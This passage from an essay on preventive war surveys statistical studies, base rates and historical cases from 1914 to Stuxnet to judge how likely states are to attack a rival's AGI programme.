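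When Levy does call a war preventive, he means that its primary cause was the wish to forestall an adverse shift in military power. Other scholars define the term more broadly. Jonathan Renshon includes action against any grave threat to national security, even a loss of prestige, and the historian Paul Schroeder includes wars to rescue a collapsing international order. Scholars working from the same list of wars will therefore count anywhere from a handful of preventive wars to dozens, depending on their definition.

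A statistical study can avoid labeling wars as preventive by testing whether war is more likely when the preventive motive is present. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, did this for pairs of states (dyads). He defined the motive in measurable terms, checked how often it was present when wars broke out, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present in both types of pair he studied, but it had no consistent effect. If he is right, finding that a state had the motive before a war does little to show that the motive caused the war, because states that stayed at peace often had it too.

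Bell and Johnson, in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), reached the opposite result with a different measure. Leaders considering a preventive war worry about a rival's future power, but the usual statistics measure its current power, so Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast future power. They found that when one state in a pair had a rising expected chance of winning a future war, the other became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory, but a very small probability of war can increase and still be very small.

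Levy suggests that studies like Lemke's might miss the effect because they measure power with a single index that combines population, iron and steel production, energy use, and the size and cost of the armed forces. Such an index tracks gradual growth well but misses sudden jumps. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because Russia was completing the trans-Siberian railway, which would let it move troops east, and figures for steel and population did not capture that. The index would also miss AGI until AGI changed a country's output or its army.

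### Iraq in 2003

The Iraq War can be classified as preventive or not. Matthew Kocher, writing for Political Violence at a Glance, calls it a preventive war because its aim was to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003), published three weeks before the invasion, said it would be the first preventive war fought by a democracy. This was consistent with Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), which found that no democracy had ever started one. Levy considers Schweller's claim too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies are more reluctant than other states to start preventive wars.

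Someone using Levy's narrow definition could leave Iraq out. Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme, but that alone doesn't settle the matter, since leaders act on what they expect. It is harder to tell whether fear of an Iraqi bomb caused the war or was used to win support for it. Levy writes that American leaders used popular fears of a bomb as a primary rationale, which leaves the cause open. If the main purpose was to remove Saddam, or to end the expense of containing him, as Coe's theory implies, prevention was secondary. Lindley's data stop in 1997, but his rule might exclude Iraq too, because a government that sets out to overthrow another looks like a revisionist.

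The war the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 will also be hard to classify. Jackson's *An Unlearned Lesson* (2026) discusses it as part of the record of regime change in the Middle East, and James Lindsay argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Questions Should Leaders Ask Before Going to War?* that the Trump administration never decided what it wanted to accomplish. Israel's strikes of June 2025 are easier to classify, since Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) describes them as an attempt to stop further progress towards the bomb.

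### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Most action against an AI programme would fall short of war, so attacks on nuclear facilities are a closer comparison than preventive wars. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps assembled a dataset of every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they argue that states do this when they feel highly threatened by the prospect of a particular country getting the bomb.

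Fuhrmann and Kreps found that past violence between the two states was a strong predictor, with an estimated coefficient of 2.845 (standard error 1.006). If there were no real link, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about once in 200 tries. Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

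An earlier version of the study, from 2009, found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. This is less alarming for AI than it sounds, because nearly all the targets were states without nuclear weapons, whose retaliation might be painful but could not destroy the attacker's cities.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists attacks on nuclear facilities up to about 2012. By then, states had attacked facilities in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times, but only a handful of those attacks happened outside wars already under way. None of the targets was a democracy, although several democracies had nuclear programmes. If the same pattern held for AI, the United States would be more likely to attack a Chinese programme than China would be to attack an American one. The evidence is thin because a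 few attackers, above all Israel and the United States, account for most of the peacetime strikes.

Counting attacks that leaders considered and then dropped gives a better idea of how often the motive was strong, but the total then depends on which governments have opened their archives or had officials who were willing to talk.

### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known figure comes from *Destined for War* (2017), by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. He and his researchers identified sixteen cases since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The exceptions were Spain's overtaking of Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the United States' overtaking of Britain in the early twentieth, and the only two cases that began after 1945, the Cold War and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990.

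Steve Chan argues in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020) that Allison's selection of cases is biased. For example, China has overtaken both Russia and Japan economically since the early 1990s, but neither shift is on the list. The list has only sixteen cases, so adding ten peaceful ones would lower the rate of war from 75 per cent to 46.

Another objection is that a war during a power shift is not necessarily fought to stop the shift. The historian Arthur Waldron points out that Japan, the rising power, attacked Russia in 1904. Allison also counts Japan as rising, but Levy thinks it acted preventively because it feared that Russia was about to pull ahead in East Asia. Similarly, Allison classes Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as rising powers challenging Britain and the United States, while Levy thinks they fought because they expected to decline, Germany relative to Russia and Japan relative to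 the United States. The ruling power did not strike first to hold down a challenger in any of these three wars.

Allison replies in an appendix that he tried to include every case since 1500, and he invites readers to propose any he missed. He agrees that sixteen cases are too few for statistical laws and denies that war is inevitable. His reply answers the charge of cherry-picking better than the one about causes. Twelve of the sixteen cases ended in war, which may show that power shifts are dangerous, but this does not give the probability that a state will attack to stop such a shift.

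### How the base rate moves with the denominator

Lindley's 29 per cent is a share of wars, so it does not give the probability that a power shift will lead to war. That base rate is the number of power shifts that led to war divided by the number of all power shifts, including those that did not lead to war.

Scholars' lists of rival states since 1816 range from fewer than 200 pairs to nearly 300. The table uses a round figure of 250 and assumes that each rivalry lasted thirty years. It also assumes that about twenty countries have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, though lists differ on that too. According to Fuhrmann's survey, other states attacked the facilities of four of these countries (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria) and seriously considered attacking those of six more (Israel, Pakistan, India, South Africa, China and North Korea). Germany was attacked only during a war already under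 way. Iraq, Iran and Syria each suffered at least one attack outside such a war, counting the 2025 strikes on Iran.

| Chances | Events | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 pairs of rivals | Lindley's 15 to 23 wars | 6 to 9 per cent per pair |
| 7,500 years of rivalry | The same wars | 0.2 to 0.3 per cent a year |
| Allison's 16 power shifts | Any war | 75 per cent |
| Allison's 16 power shifts | The three wars in which Levy sees a preventive motive | 19 per cent |
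| 20 nuclear programmes | At least one attack outside an existing war | 15 per cent |
| 20 nuclear programmes | At least one attack, or serious thought of one | 50 per cent |

A forecaster who started from years of rivalry would put the chance of a preventive war between the United States and China in the next decade at 2 or 3 per cent, while one who started from Allison's cases might put it at 75 per cent.

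Years of rivalry are too calm a comparison for AGI, because the balance of power changed little in most of them. Counting only large shifts leaves very few cases. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. Nuclear programmes are probably the best match, because they too promise a sudden jump in power and the attacks on them have mostly fallen short of war. But the countries bombed were much weaker than China or the United States, so 15 per cent is probably too high an estimate of the chance that either would openly attack the other.

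### No attacks between nuclear powers

On the public record, no nuclear-armed state has openly used force against another to stop a power shift. India and Pakistan have fought since both acquired nuclear weapons, but over territory and terrorism. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Fuhrmann reports that the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969.

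Zero attacks do not mean zero probability. If an attack has probability p on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the chance of seeing none in n occasions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians commonly ask how large p could be before a run of zeros would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With 20 occasions and no attack, p could be as high as about 15 per cent, though it may be far lower.

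The bound depends on n, the number of opportunities for preventive war. Counting only the moments when one nuclear power watched another make a large gain might give five. The shortcut is inaccurate for so small a number, but the exact bound is 45 per cent, which rules out very little. Another option is to count each year in which a pair of hostile states both had the bomb. This gives about 240 for the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, India with Pakistan and China, and the Soviet Union with China until 1989. The bound then falls to 1.25 per cent a year, or around 12 per cent over a decade.

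But those 240 years are not independent, because the same governments were often in charge from one year to the next and the same fear of retaliation restrained them. If that fear explains all the quiet years, they are closer to one long observation than to 240. They would offer little reassurance to a government that thought AGI would let it disarm its rival, or let its rival disarm it.

The count of zero also covers only open force. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2017 that the United States had used cyber and electronic attacks to sabotage North Korea's missile programme, years after North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb. Estimates of the risk of covert sabotage between nuclear powers should therefore start above zero.

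### Concessions and the novelty of AGI

Counts of preventive wars leave out cases where a declining state gave way, as Britain did to the rising United States at the end of the nineteenth century. They also leave out crises that were settled before fighting began. In 1994 the American defence secretary, William Perry, was prepared to risk a war over North Korea's nuclear programme, but a deal ended the crisis for a time. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack can deter a state from arming at all, and then too there is no war to count. Preventive motives can therefore shape much of what states do even when the count of preventive wars is low. A peaceful settlement over AI might likewise involve one side giving up something large under threat.

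AGI might also produce a kind of power shift that the datasets do not contain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Even a much smaller acceleration would be unusual compared with past power shifts, which mostly took decades.

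Levy, like Powell, thinks a fast shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one. He adds that the pressure for preventive war grows if the shift looks permanent and if two states dominate the international system, and shrinks if the state attacked could rebuild within a few years. A state could probably rebuild datacentres that quickly. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (Krainin and colleagues, 2022) uses a formal model to show that less probable but more extreme shifts carry the greatest risk of war. Many people see AGI as this kind of shift, but the paper's historical evidence concerns interest rates and does not test the model's result.

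## What government records show about decisions to strike or hold back

Minutes, memoranda, diaries and, for one crisis, secret tape recordings give some evidence of what leaders thought their options were, which counts of past wars can't provide. The best-documented cases include Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941, whose governments expected to grow weaker and went to war, and several governments that considered attacking a rival but held back.

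### Germany in 1914

German generals worried about Russia's recovery from its defeat by Japan in 1905. Russia was using French loans to build railways towards its western border, and in 1914 it approved a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about two fifths by 1917. Germany planned to win a two-front war by defeating France within weeks and then turning east. The plan would work only if Russia was slow to mobilise, and each new railway line made that less likely.

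Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. In the spring of 1914 he urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a preventive war while Germany could still win. Jagow later said that he had refused.

In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany could restrain its ally Austria-Hungary, support a quick Austrian war against Serbia and hope that Russia stayed out, or prepare to fight Russia and France. On 5 July the Kaiser promised Austria-Hungary full support. He and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought that Russia might well back down, and that if it didn't, Germany would do better to fight in 1914 than in 1917. Russia mobilised, and on 1 August Germany declared war on it.

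Historians still disagree about how much fear of Russia mattered. Fritz Fischer, who reopened the question in the 1960s, thought Germany's leaders used the crisis to try to dominate Europe. Others think they mainly wanted to save their only reliable ally and gambled that the war would stay small. On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's conciliatory reply to an Austrian ultimatum and decided there was no longer any reason to fight, which doesn't fit a settled plan for preventive war. Fear of Russia probably explains German leaders' willingness to risk a great war better than their desire for a small one.

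French and German generals mistakenly believed that attackers had a large advantage on land, according to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study Karl Mueller led for the US Air Force. This belief made waiting look more dangerous than it was. Leaders who believed that AI had given cyberattackers a similar advantage might feel the same pressure to strike first.

### Japan in 1941

Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States, which opposed its war in China. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and American officials applied the freeze so strictly that oil shipments stopped. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan had enough oil for about two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. Japan's fleet was about 70 per cent as large as the American fleet in late 1941, and Japanese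 planners expected American shipbuilding to cut that to about 30 per cent by 1944.

On 1 November 1941 Japan's civilian and military leaders considered putting up with the embargo, going to war at once, or preparing for war while negotiating until a fixed date. They chose the third option. The United States wanted Japanese troops out of China, the army refused to give up what it had been fighting for there since 1937, and on 1 December the government confirmed its decision to attack. The recorded argument was mostly about time. The prime minister, Hideki Tojo, told a conference in the emperor's presence that in two years Japan would have no oil for its forces, while the United States would be stronger in the Pacific.

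Japan's leaders, who did not expect to conquer the United States, planned to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, fortify the western Pacific and hold out until the Americans tired of fighting. They badly misjudged the American response. As an essay on the History News Network points out, Pearl Harbor persuaded Americans to fight for as long as it took.

The oil embargo on Japan did not use force, but it caused the sudden power shift that Japan went to war over, because without imported oil the Japanese navy would be unable to fight after a certain date. Export controls on chips also deny a rival something it can't easily make, but a country short of advanced chips still has a working navy and faces no such deadline.

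### Copeland's theory of decline and war

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, built a general theory on cases like these in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argues that major wars usually start when a dominant military power becomes convinced that it faces a deep decline it can't reverse. If there are several other great powers, the declining state has to be clearly stronger than each of them before it will attack, since a long war against one would leave it exposed to the rest. If there is only one, it may attack even when the two are equal. Rendall and colleagues cite Copeland when they warn that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. A contest between the United States and China looks like the two-power case, which is the more dangerous one in Copeland's theory.

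The main objection to Copeland's theory is that great powers often decline but seldom start major wars over it. The Soviet Union, for example, gave up its empire in Eastern Europe in 1989 without a fight. Copeland answers that declining states try safer measures first, and go to war only if those fail and they expect a steep enough fall. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can say that any state that stayed at peace did not expect to fall far. Critics also doubt his account of 1939, which rests on German fear of Russian growth and gives little weight to Hitler's ideology.

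The United States after 1945 fits Copeland's theory poorly. It was the stronger of two great powers and knew it would lose its nuclear monopoly, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union.

### The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

American officials expected from the start that the Soviet Union would get the atomic bomb, and some wanted to act before it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project that built the first bombs, told Congress in January 1946 that the only acceptable outcomes were an enforceable world agreement outlawing atomic weapons or a monopoly for the United States and its allies. In June 1948 staff and students at the Air War College concluded that the country could be secure only if it attacked with weapons of mass destruction before the Soviets had any. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, explains that the airmen thought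 it logical to destroy enemy bombers first because no defence could stop them all. RAND notes that air force officers also stood to gain from this argument, because a strategy of striking first would bring their service money at the expense of the army and navy.

President Truman tried to get international control of atomic weapons, failed, and settled on deterrence. NSC-68, an April 1950 policy paper that he approved, rejected preventive war. Some officials revived the idea within months, when North Korea invaded the South and many in Washington blamed Moscow. The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should start a war and become the first "aggressor for peace". Truman rebuked him. The air force removed a general, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he was ready to destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week. Stuart Symington, a former air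 force secretary, sent Truman a plan that could have ended in the atomic bombing of Russia, and Truman dismissed it in a note as "Top Secret malarky". But Truman's diary shows that he thought about ending the Korean War by giving Stalin a nuclear ultimatum.

Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, had a better opportunity to strike and thought harder about it. The American arsenal had grown from about 250 bombs in 1950 to about 1,000, while the Soviet Union had perhaps 50 in 1952. In an exercise called Project Solarium, he had three teams of experts argue for different strategies. One team defended containment, the existing policy of blocking Soviet expansion. Another wanted to draw a line on the map and threaten massive retaliation if the Soviets crossed it. The third wanted to push Soviet power back, even at some risk of war. The committee running the exercise suggested a fourth strategy of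 giving the Soviets two years to come to terms or face the prospect of general war, but Eisenhower's chief foreign policy advisers rejected it out of hand.

After the Soviets tested a far more powerful bomb in August 1953, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ready to retaliate indefinitely might drive the country into war or dictatorship. The government would then have to ask whether it owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment it could choose. This resembles Powell's point that deterring a rival indefinitely can come to look more expensive than fighting. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, briefed Eisenhower on a proposal to consider provoking a war before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the United States. He gave no clear answer. The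 next month he asked his National Security Council whether the country should now prepare to fight the Soviet Union, and said he had raised the question before and meant it seriously.

Seven weeks after that meeting, Eisenhower told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. In January 1955 he approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war. Both he and Truman kept the option of a preemptive strike if a Soviet attack seemed imminent.

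Marc Trachtenberg, the historian whose article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) gathered much of this evidence, thinks that worry about the changing nuclear balance strongly shaped American policy, and that preventive thinking was far from a fringe view. RAND relies heavily on his work but stresses that few people called for war. Both can be right, because many officials who considered preventive war never recommended it. Trachtenberg also gives a military reason for Truman's restraint. In 1950 American bombs could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe, so the years of nuclear monopoly were a worse opportunity to attack than they seem.

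### The United States and China's bomb, 1960 to 1964

Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than most of his experts did. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA director that the president thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be intolerable. Officials worried less that China might attack the United States than that its neighbours might give in to Chinese pressure or build their own bombs.

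Drawing on declassified files, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000) recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that the Joint Chiefs listed ways of coercing China in April 1963. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure and propaganda to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon, and included a blockade, sabotage by Nationalist Chinese forces from Taiwan, and conventional bombing. In his covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called overt military force unrealistic, but he thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender.

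In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba that he had approved. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. The plan needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites instead.

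By then Kennedy was dead, and a State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, had begun the first thorough study of whether an attack made sense. He had already concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. He thought China would have strong reasons to be careful, since it would be within range of American weapons for years before it could hit the United States. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has pointed out that a major State Department study from October 1963 described the bomb's direct military value to China as a deterrent against attack on Chinese territory. Johnson's new study, finished in April 1964, found that an attack was likely to have serious drawbacks and achieve little.

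On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it would be better to let China test its bomb than to make an unprovoked attack alone. They would reconsider if the United States and China began fighting for some other reason, and they would ask the Soviets again about acting together. Johnson approved this the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Bundy in effect that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

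### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union was considering an attack on China. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and was working on missiles that could reach Soviet cities. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and in August they clashed again in Central Asia. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.

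The fullest account of the debate in Moscow comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected. He wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use very large nuclear weapons to remove the Chinese threat for good, that others preferred a limited strike on China's nuclear sites, and that opponents feared an endless war with an enormous country. According to Shevchenko, the Soviet embassy in Washington also warned that the United States might not stay passive. President Nixon did tell his advisers that it would be against American interests for China to be crushed.

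The Soviet Union did not attack. Its prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began in October. China kept its bomb. These events fit equally well with a threat that Moscow meant only as pressure and a real plan that more cautious officials stopped. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow ever intended to act.

### The Cuban missile crisis

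In October 1962 Kennedy reversed a rival's gain without attacking, but he accepted a serious risk of nuclear war to do it. American spy planes had found the Soviets installing missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States. The Joint Chiefs thought the missiles changed the military balance substantially, while the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought they hardly changed it.

Kennedy's advisers considered diplomacy, a naval blockade, an air strike and an invasion. According to RAND, they had been discussing an air strike for some time before they asked the military how well it would work. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and a single surviving missile might destroy a city. Kennedy chose the blockade. The crisis ended after thirteen days, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private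 one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Americans did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

Rendall and colleagues take the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a government might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage in AI, especially if the rival's systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. Copeland similarly interprets the crisis as a risk American leaders took to avoid decline. The comparison makes brinkmanship over AI easier to imagine than a deliberate war. It is a weaker guide to how such a confrontation would end, because American aircraft could count the Soviet missiles as they were loaded onto ships, while a country that agreed to give up an AI model could secretly keep a copy.

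### Why governments held back

According to RAND, the decision depends on how certain it is that the rival will attack later and how much better it would be to strike first. Leaders usually find the threat uncertain and the advantage of striking first small, so they turn to deterrence, as the Americans did with the first Soviet bombs. The choice is much harder when the advantage looks large but the threat is still uncertain. A rival's AGI project would present that choice to anyone who believes AGI could give a decisive strategic advantage.

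Intelligence about weapons programmes was often wrong in ways that would have ruined an attack. The CIA assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the first bombs of the other nuclear powers had. Analysts wrongly concluded that a plant at Baotou contained a plutonium reactor. They also thought that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, and Robert Johnson wrote that it might be impossible to complete, but it had made its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. The bomb that China exploded that October used uranium, so a raid on Baotou alone would have missed the plant that mattered most. An outsider who judged a rival's AI programme by its largest datacentres could make the same mistake if the rival had found a method that needed less compute.

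Robert Johnson thought that even a successful raid would delay China by only four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground behind stronger air defences. RAND argues more generally that to remove a nuclear threat permanently, an attacker usually has to replace the government that wanted the weapons.

The danger of a wider war counted heavily against a strike. China might have hit Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Chinese or Soviet leaders could also have mistaken limited bombing deep inside China for the start of a full-scale attack. President Johnson was trying to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and an attack on its nuclear sites would have made that much harder.

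Allies mostly discouraged attacks, though some encouraged them. In July 1950 American officials asked the British whether Chinese intervention in Korea should lead to an attack on the Soviet Union, got no support, and dropped the idea. But Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's ruler, demanded strikes after China's nuclear test, and Winston Churchill suggested to Eisenhower in December 1953 that the West might have to act before the Soviet Union had as many bombs as the United States.

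Moral objections appear throughout the documents. Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war when the United States bombed Hiroshima, said in 1948 that Americans would be "terribly miscast" as conquerors. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. Eisenhower wrote in his diary in 1956 that even a preemptive attack would go against American traditions, and that Congress could hardly declare war in secret. These objections seem sincere, but most of the people who made them also had practical reasons to hold back, so nobody can tell how far moral objections alone would have restrained them if they had expected to win with few losses.

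Leaders could also hope that the rival would change. George Kennan, the diplomat who first argued for containment, expected Soviet power to mellow or break up if the West was patient. With China, officials only needed it to stay as cautious as it already was. It stayed cautious, and Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Waiting was easier because the United States could still retaliate if either country attacked.

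### How much depends on the leader

Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, argues in *All Options on the Table* (2021) that the decision to use force against a nuclear programme depends largely on the individual leader. Leaders come to office with beliefs about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and whether they could deter a particular adversary that acquired them. Those pessimistic on both points are more likely to consider an attack and to order one. The contrast between Kennedy and Johnson supports her argument, since both faced the same Chinese programme and had many of the same advisers.

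But other things had changed by September 1964. The Soviets had refused to help, Robert Johnson had set out the drawbacks of an attack, the war in Vietnam was growing, and the president was running as the peace candidate in an election seven weeks away. Burr and Richelson think nobody will ever know whether Kennedy would have attacked.

If Whitlark is right, the risk of an attack over AI depends a good deal on what leaders in Washington and Beijing already believe about AGI. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make an attack less likely. That could change quickly if an election brought in a leader who took superintelligence seriously, or if one frightening demonstration persuaded a current leader to do so.

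### Gaps in the record

Participants often described these decisions misleadingly afterwards. Bundy wrote in 1988 that the White House's discussions of attacking China had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But the files contain contingency plans for air attacks and show that Bundy himself sounded out the Soviets. Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban crisis makes him look like an early opponent of attack, but his brother's secret recordings show that he was more hawkish at first. The memoir's editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted in 1989 that he had removed an explicit reference to the deal over the missiles in Turkey. Later in the First World War, Bethmann Hollweg said that it had been, in a sense, a preventive war, but by then he had reason to blame the generals who had advised him. The diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler, records Bethmann Hollweg's gloom about Russia's growth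 in July 1914, but the entries for those weeks survive on loose sheets that some historians think Riezler rewrote.

Secrecy leaves other gaps in the record. Most of the detail about Kennedy's options became public only when the National Security Archive (2001) publicised Burr and Richelson's findings, nearly forty years after the events. The US government was still withholding most of Robert Johnson's study of an attack, and Burr and Richelson could find no details of what a joint American and Taiwanese planning group had done. Historians have seen far less of the Soviet leadership's records from 1969. The documented cases of restraint are therefore mostly American, and they may make restraint look more deliberate than it was elsewhere.

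Leaders also say things that nobody writes down. Kennedy used to muse aloud about sending an unmarked plane to destroy China's nuclear facilities. Historians know this because William Foster, the head of his arms control agency, mentioned it to an interviewer in 1964, and the government kept that interview secret until 1994.

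## What attacks and sabotage against nuclear programmes achieved

Kennedy and Johnson considered bombing China's nuclear sites but didn't, so we don't know what that would have achieved. Israel and the United States have since attacked nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, mostly from the air but once with malicious software. These operations are the closest precedent for an attack on a rival's AI programme. Estimates of the delay they caused are partly guesswork, because nobody can observe how far a programme would have got without the attack, but it is easier to establish what the target did next.

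### Iraq's Osirak reactor

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France in 1976 and installed it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had started up. The Israeli government believed that Iraq wanted the reactor for a secret weapons programme. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* recounts that the government also argued it could not wait, because bombing a working reactor might cause a meltdown.

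Israel's raid on Osirak looks like a success because Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and never made a bomb, but this is disputed. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israel's military intelligence, claimed that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed" after Israel bombed them. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes his claim, citing what UN inspectors found in Iraq ten years after the raid.

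Even without the raid, the Osirak reactor probably would not have produced a bomb. Its design did not suit plutonium production, and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if Iraq had tried. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from new Iraqi sources that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the raid and started one in response. Without the reactor, Iraqi scientists had to enrich uranium, which was harder and slower, and they wasted a great deal of effort. Even so, by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

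Osirak still posed some risk. Braut-Hegghammer explains in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, that Iraq wanted the reactor for know-how it could use if it later acquired a better reactor outside international inspection. Saddam Hussein was also fighting a long war with Iran, and he might have begun a weapons programme in the 1980s even without Israel's raid. Her evidence about what Iraq did after the raid is stronger than any evidence could be about what it would have done without it.

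Iraq's invasion of Kuwait finally led to the end of its nuclear programme. The American-led coalition bombed Iraqi nuclear plants in the 1991 Gulf War with limited success because, as *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) points out, it did not know which plants existed or where they were. Israel had known exactly where to aim in 1981, but by 1991 the programme was larger and Iraq's enemies could not find most of it. Inspectors found and dismantled most of the programme after the war.

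### Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. American officials said the following April that the building had contained a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared the site. It let inspectors visit once, in 2008, and they found traces of uranium.

Syria did not retaliate for Israel's raid, and nobody has found evidence that it tried to rebuild. No other attack on a nuclear programme so clearly achieved what the attacker wanted. Syria had put the whole project in one place and could hardly replace it without North Korea. Israel also did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, act as if he had nothing to avenge.

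Israel could not have counted on Assad not to retaliate. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli analysis of the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar, lists the risks of such an attack, from international sanctions to all-out war, particularly with a country that borders Israel, as Syria does. The doctrine is Israel's policy of denying nuclear weapons to hostile states in its region, and is named after Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the Osirak raid. The analysis also mentions the case for waiting, since a hostile government might fall or give up its programme under pressure, as Libya's did. Syria's civil war began in 2011 and would probably have ended the al-Kibar project anyway, though perhaps not before the reactor had produced some plutonium.

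### Stuxnet and the killing of scientists

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the part that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant before security researchers discovered it in 2010. *After Stuxnet* (Van Dine, 2017) describes how the worm worked through the plant's control systems. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* distinguishes two versions, a complex early one that raised the pressure inside the centrifuges and a simpler later one that changed their speed. Operators meanwhile saw normal readings on their screens. Iran's centrifuges often broke on their own, so its engineers had little reason to suspect sabotage.

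Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz around the end of 2009, and outside analysts have suggested that Stuxnet broke many of them. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration estimated that it delayed Iran's programme by eighteen months to two years. The Cato Institute quotes several sceptics who doubt the delay was nearly that long, and points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Stuxnet therefore did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, but the figures don't show how much more Iran would have made without it. Delay may not have been the only aim. Langner suspects that the creators of Stuxnet came to value it as an experiment with a new type of weapon.

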